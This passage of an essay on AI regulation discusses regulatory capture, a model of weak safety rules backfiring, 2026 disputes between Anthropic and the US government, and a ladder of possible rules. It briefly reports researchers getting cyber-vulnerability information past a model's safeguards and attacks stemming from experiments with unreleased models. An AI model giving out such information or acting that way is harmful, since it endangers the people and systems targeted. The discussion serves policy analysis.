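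According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this accusation when he called Amodei's November 2026 proposals "regulatory capture". The charge is worth taking seriously, but a company's selfish reasons for supporting a rule do not show that the rule is bad. Whom the rule burdens matters more. California's revenue threshold, for example, spares most start-ups. A rule that made every new entrant pass a test designed around Anthropic's models would be much more suspect.

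Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, explains why a test of that kind would do lasting damage. The first companies in a market are the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their technology. Later companies have a reason to copy the established approach, even if a different one would be better. For AI safety, this could mean that the official tests do not fit a kind of model that is easier to control, so nobody explores it.

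Capture can also leave an industry with too little regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would produce no rules, weak rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned the industry's power to set the agenda. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about four events, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate influence. This count shows that journalists often describe these tactics, but not how the law would have looked without them.

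Whether capture is a reason against regulation depends on how companies use their influence. If large companies use safety rules to shut out rivals, a new rule may do more harm than good. If they mostly try to prevent or weaken rules, a captured legislature leaves citizens roughly where private provision left them, and giving up on regulation because of capture would give the industry the result it wanted.

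### A weak rule that makes products less safe

A rule can also backfire without lobbying. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies. The first, a developer, builds a general-purpose model and chooses how safe and how capable to make it. The second, a specialist, then improves it for a particular use, such as healthcare, and sells it. The two share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

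To put their basic example in dollars, suppose each point of safety adds $1 million to revenue, which the two companies split equally, and contributing x points costs a company $10,000 times x². Each company stops at 25 points, because the next point would cost it more than the $500,000 it would get back, so the finished product has 50 points.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 40 points, which is fewer than it already has. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist must supply all 40 points to stay in business. The developer then gets half of the $40 million in revenue and pays nothing for safety. Its profit from safety rises from $18.75 million to $20 million, so it stops contributing and the product becomes less safe.

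| | No rule | Specialist's product must have 40 points | Developer must supply 50 points, finished product must have 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contribution | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Specialist's contribution | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| Total safety | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Developer's profit from safety | $18.75 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| Specialist's profit from safety | $18.75 million | $4 million | $25 million |

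The last column shows a stronger rule that makes both companies richer. Each would like the other to contribute more, and the law makes a promise to do so credible. Without the law, neither could trust that promise, because the other would save money by breaking it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in a wide range of games like this one, some weak rule backfires if the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. A minimum safety level for the specialist cannot backfire if it is at least as high as the level the companies would have reached anyway. A rule that targets only the developer does not backfire either.

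The model gives a reason not to regulate only the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI, though that might seem the less intrusive policy. It is less relevant to laws such as California's, which place duties on frontier developers. It also assumes that customers pay for safety, so that developers take some voluntary precautions that a weak rule could lead them to drop. But customers pay little to protect strangers from a catastrophe, and if developers are taking no voluntary precautions against one, a weak rule can't lead them to do less.

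### Acting before anyone knows enough

Regulators may choose the wrong rule because they do not understand the technology. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

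Winter and Bullock therefore recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. To prepare, governments would hire experts, collect confidential reports, protect whistleblowers and evaluate models. Winter and Bullock reason that AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that governments will have to oversee it because of its military uses. Since an agency needs years to build expertise, it should start before the need is obvious. They would have governments spend almost without limit on this preparation, because they think even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost.

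That last claim is too generous. A 5% chance of helping is a poor reason to fund one measure if the same experts could work on another with a 50% chance, and an agency with an almost unlimited budget would have many opportunities to serve its own interests. But the main proposal would cost little. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to send the government a report every few months. It never finalized the rule, and Trump's officials abandoned it.

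Callander identifies a drawback of waiting that this strategy underestimates. As an industry grows, it gains employees who vote, money for campaigns and a public that likes its products. By the time policymakers know which rule is best, they may no longer be able to impose it. The cryptocurrency industry, for example, was the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Frontier developers are already far larger than they were when Callander wrote, so the government may have less time to learn than it would like.

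Legislators can reduce this conflict by passing conditional rules, which Winter and Bullock also suggest. For example, a law could require stronger security once independent tests show that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. Developers would still lobby over the meaning of "expert-level", but legislators would have decided the consequence before knowing which company would face it. Callander also recommends creating a dedicated AI agency early, to make regulatory capture less likely.

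Conditional rules can still miss dangers that nobody expected. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States came from badly designed experiments with unreleased models. A law that applied only when a developer released a model would not have covered those experiments. They also cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments went wrong. This is strong evidence that regulators should collect information before settling on detailed rules and that waiting for a release is too late.

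### When the state becomes the danger

Even a knowledgeable and honest regulator would have power over developers and, through them, over everyone who uses AI. Ball's main practical reason for supporting rules on catastrophic risk is that he fears this power. In the Hyperdimensional essay, he predicts that security agencies will try to control frontier AI once they understand its military value, perhaps keeping it for themselves and people they trust. He thinks libertarians who deny the risks only delay this a little, and would do better to define a narrow role for the state before officials define a broad one.

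If Ball is right, the alternative to a safety statute in the third premise is whatever control officials improvise in a crisis, rather than a free market. Two disputes in 2026 suggest that he is at least partly right.

The earlier dispute began with a contract in June 2024, when Anthropic agreed to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for classified work. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, a conversation with Mounk, Ball says that the contract prohibited some uses and that the Trump administration expanded it in July 2025 with nearly the same restrictions. That autumn a new official decided the restrictions were too strict. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the department demanded that Anthropic allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous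 lethal weapons. Anthropic refused.

The department could have found another supplier. Instead, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with every other defence contractor. Mounk says this designation is usually for companies, such as Huawei, that a foreign state effectively controls. Tuccille (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, distinguishes a buyer's right to refuse a deal from a government's power to punish a seller who refuses.

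Federal judge Rita Lin drew a similar line in a preliminary injunction that, according to Just Security, left the government free to stop using Claude but blocked the wider blacklisting. The court noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and a $200 million contract in the same period, before calling it a sabotage risk. A policy fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in its *Federal Judge Issues Preliminary Injunction, Citing Due Process and First Amendment Concerns*, said the case raised serious questions about the government's power to punish a company for its speech.

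The injunction shows that courts can restrain this power, but the statute behind the designation makes that harder. If the government limits disclosure of its decision, the statute bars federal courts from reviewing certain government actions. Lawfare's analysis found several ways around this bar. A company with less money for lawyers might not have been able to try them.

A company has no vote or dignity to lose, so a republican would worry about its freedom mainly because of what officials could make it do to citizens. Ball explains that American law generally stops the government from tapping someone's phone without a warrant but lets it buy and analyse commercial data about the same person. Until recently, the expense of human analysts protected most people from this kind of surveillance. AI agents could follow millions of people at almost no cost, without any change in the law.

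Anthropic's refusal gave citizens some protection, but not the kind that satisfies the republican test. People who are protected from mass surveillance only by a developer's scruples still depend on a kind master, and another developer may accept the contract. Mounk is right that neither private executives nor a government with such tools should have uncontrolled power. A statute limiting how officials may analyse citizens' data would protect people better than either side's contract terms.

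The later dispute was about safety. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export restrictions now applied to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Amazon researchers had found a way to get information about cyber vulnerabilities from Fable 5 despite its safeguards. The order forbade access by foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Since Anthropic could not reliably separate them from other users, it shut both models down for everyone. After private talks with the White House, Fable 5 was available again by mid-July with tighter safeguards.

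The White House had said that its system for evaluating frontier models was voluntary and not a form of licensing. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), also from Cato, calls it a licensing system in disguise. Londoño opposes formal approval too, but thinks it would at least force officials to publish reasons, hear criticism and stay within limits set by Congress. The blogger Zvi argues in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that governments that fail to pass reasonable rules end up imposing worse ones in a hurry.

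### What a safety regulator would have to answer for

We can work out what the republican test demands of a regulator by asking what would stop its officials from doing as they pleased.

Regulators must publish their criteria so that people can show when a decision broke the rules. They must also give written reasons so that people can compare each decision with the criteria. Someone independent must be able to overturn a decision, or bad reasons would have no consequences. The legislature must define the regulator's powers and be able to change them, so that the public has some control over the criteria. It must also limit officials' discretion over whom they target and which penalties they use. If a regulator could respond to a disagreement about testing by cancelling unrelated contracts, developers would have good reason to flatter it.

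In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law in Singling Out Anthropic's Latest Models*, Frazier (2026) judges the June restriction by similar standards, drawn from the rule of law. Together with Londoño's account, these standards give a fairly complete test.

| Requirement | What happened in June |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | The public had no standard for when a model was too dangerous, and developers had no warning that officials would use export controls |
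| Written reasons | Anthropic, not the government, disclosed the decision, and officials relied on verbal evidence |
| Appeal | Anthropic got the restriction lifted by negotiating in private |
| Legislative control | Lawyers doubted that Congress had meant export law to cover access to AI models |
| Limited discretion | Officials restricted one company, although others offered models with advanced cyber capabilities |

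Frazier and Londoño are mostly concerned with protecting developers, but outsiders need the same protections when officials are too lenient. If only a developer can appeal, every challenge pushes the regulator towards approving more models. People who would bear the risk, or an organisation acting for them, should also be able to challenge a decision to allow a release. This need not give each of them a veto, since a court could require officials to reconsider evidence they had ignored.

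The need for secrecy makes this difficult, because a written explanation of how a model helps attackers could itself help them. A regulator could publish a summary and give the full reasons to a court and a legislative committee. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects security concerns to bring AI under tighter state control regardless of anyone's preferences. He would therefore divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. This division slows decisions, but it prevents any single official from suppressing or inventing findings.

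Winter and Bullock, by contrast, want officials to have enough discretion to update definitions as the technology changes. They would limit what Congress delegates and keep agencies responsive to Congress and the White House. The disputes of 2026 make responsiveness to the White House a doubtful safeguard. It would be better to let officials revise technical definitions but leave the list of penalties to legislators, who can predict abuses of power more easily than advances in AI.

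Cato has kept calling for limits on the government since the summer. In October, Londoño (2026) argued in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that few clear rules restrict the government's power to sanction AI companies, which puts protected speech at risk. But the president can veto a bill that restricts the executive. Londoño (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that new safety laws face the same obstacle, because the administration prefers light regulation. A bill that combined modest duties for developers with firm limits on officials might attract votes from both sides, though signing it would mean the president giving up a power he has already used.

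### A ladder of rules

Whether the third premise holds depends on the rule, because rules differ in what they prevent and how much power they give officials. The table shows what an advocate of each kind of rule would have to show, starting with the least restrictive.

| Rule | Best justification | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nobody can correct or control a risk they cannot see | Voluntary reports leave out important facts |
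| Compulsory audit | Developers bear too little of the harm to check themselves properly, and they can dismiss testers they hire voluntarily | Independent auditors find serious faults that developers miss or play down |
| Power to block a release | A developer should not decide alone to expose outsiders to grave danger | A particular model is dangerous, and milder measures would not be enough |
| Licensing | A public authority should set the level of risk before anyone faces it | Dangerous models would escape notice without advance review, and officials could recognise them |
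| Prohibition | Developers cannot make the risk acceptable or compensate everyone who bears it | No available precaution is adequate, and a ban would reduce the worldwide risk |

A disclosure requirement is easy to justify. It costs developers little, and even people who reject every stronger rule need the information to argue that the risks are small. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for going further than California, whose reporting requirement can miss an intrusion that injures nobody. After that summer's failures, a director at LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting backed by a power to investigate.

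Winter and Bullock treat audits as the next step, and the evidence for them is good too. METR's review of Anthropic found weaknesses that the company's own report had not made clear, and the Gujarat trial showed that an audit's reliability depends heavily on who appoints the auditor. Both the economic and the republican arguments support audits. A libertarian who accepts Nozick's account of risk could also accept them, since a developer that must open its records loses very little compared with someone facing an unknown danger.

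Legislators need less evidence to create a power to block releases than officials need to use it. Legislators need to believe that a dangerous release is reasonably likely at some point and that the regulator would meet the requirements above. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, describes a suitable design. The government would bear the burden of proof, and no restriction could continue without an independently validated finding and a written decision. Courts could review orders, which would lapse if officials missed their deadlines.

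Anthropic's response to the June restriction belongs on this rung. Frazier quotes the company's view that government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Officials had just shut the company down, so it had a strong reason to favor fair procedures. Still, it accepted in principle a power that no American state law grants.

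Amodei's November essay covers more than one rung. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. He would also let the government block risky training, which would cover accidents that happen before release, like those of the summer. He would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A waiting period fixed by statute has an advantage for republicans, because it leaves officials nothing to bargain with. The power to block training is harder to justify than the power to block a release, since officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. They would need evidence from smaller models or from the developer's security, and they would probably be wrong more often.

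Licensing moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, a licensing authority can refuse its release, whereas a regulator that must prove danger has to allow it. The Kantian argument and the *Kalkar* standard both support public approval in advance, and *Öneryildiz* lists licensing among the rules a state should have for dangerous activities. Anderljung and Korinek, writing in Lawfare, compare AI with aviation, where officials approve a new aircraft before it flies. But aviation officials have tests that reliably distinguish safe aircraft from unsafe ones, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that AI developers have nothing equivalent. If no developer can yet prove that its best model is safe, a licensing authority must either set a strict standard that in effect bans these models or approve models that its officials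 do not understand.

Licensing also needs stronger evidence because it delays every model. Suppose, to use invented figures, that developers release ten frontier models a year, that a review takes three months, and that each delay costs society $6 billion. Blocking one suspicious model for three months is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. Reviewing all ten costs $60 billion, so licensing has to cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by more than 3 percentage points. If reviews took nine days, licensing would only have to cut it by a tenth as much, which is a good reason to build the regulator's expertise before requiring licenses.

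The political risk of licensing is just as serious. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials who can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. They might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons and later for limits on a model's political output. A developer that needs a new permit every few months has strong reasons to please whoever grants it. Narrow criteria and quick appeals would reduce this risk, but they would have to work much better than American institutions did in June.

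The strictest proposal considered here is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. That month, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

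Soares's argument about apocalypse insurance can justify a ban if developers could never afford the premiums. An economist could also support a ban if the expected harm exceeded all the benefits even with the best precautions. Both arguments need evidence about the size of the risk that no one, including METR, has been able to provide. Republican theorists might like that a clear ban leaves officials little discretion, but if the ban relied on a list of precursor traits, whoever interpreted the list would still have some.

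A ban also has to work outside the country that passes it. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting developers in democracies would lower the long-run risk, because authoritarian states would probably keep developing AI. They add that powerful AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic. Supporters of a ban can answer the first point with an international agreement, provided that governments can detect secret development and are willing to stop it. The same agreement would protect people in countries with no frontier developers, who have no vote in Washington or Beijing. But it would require inspectors with access to the world's most sensitive computing sites. Those inspectors would have to meet every requirement that applies to a national regulator, and there is no world legislature to enforce those requirements.
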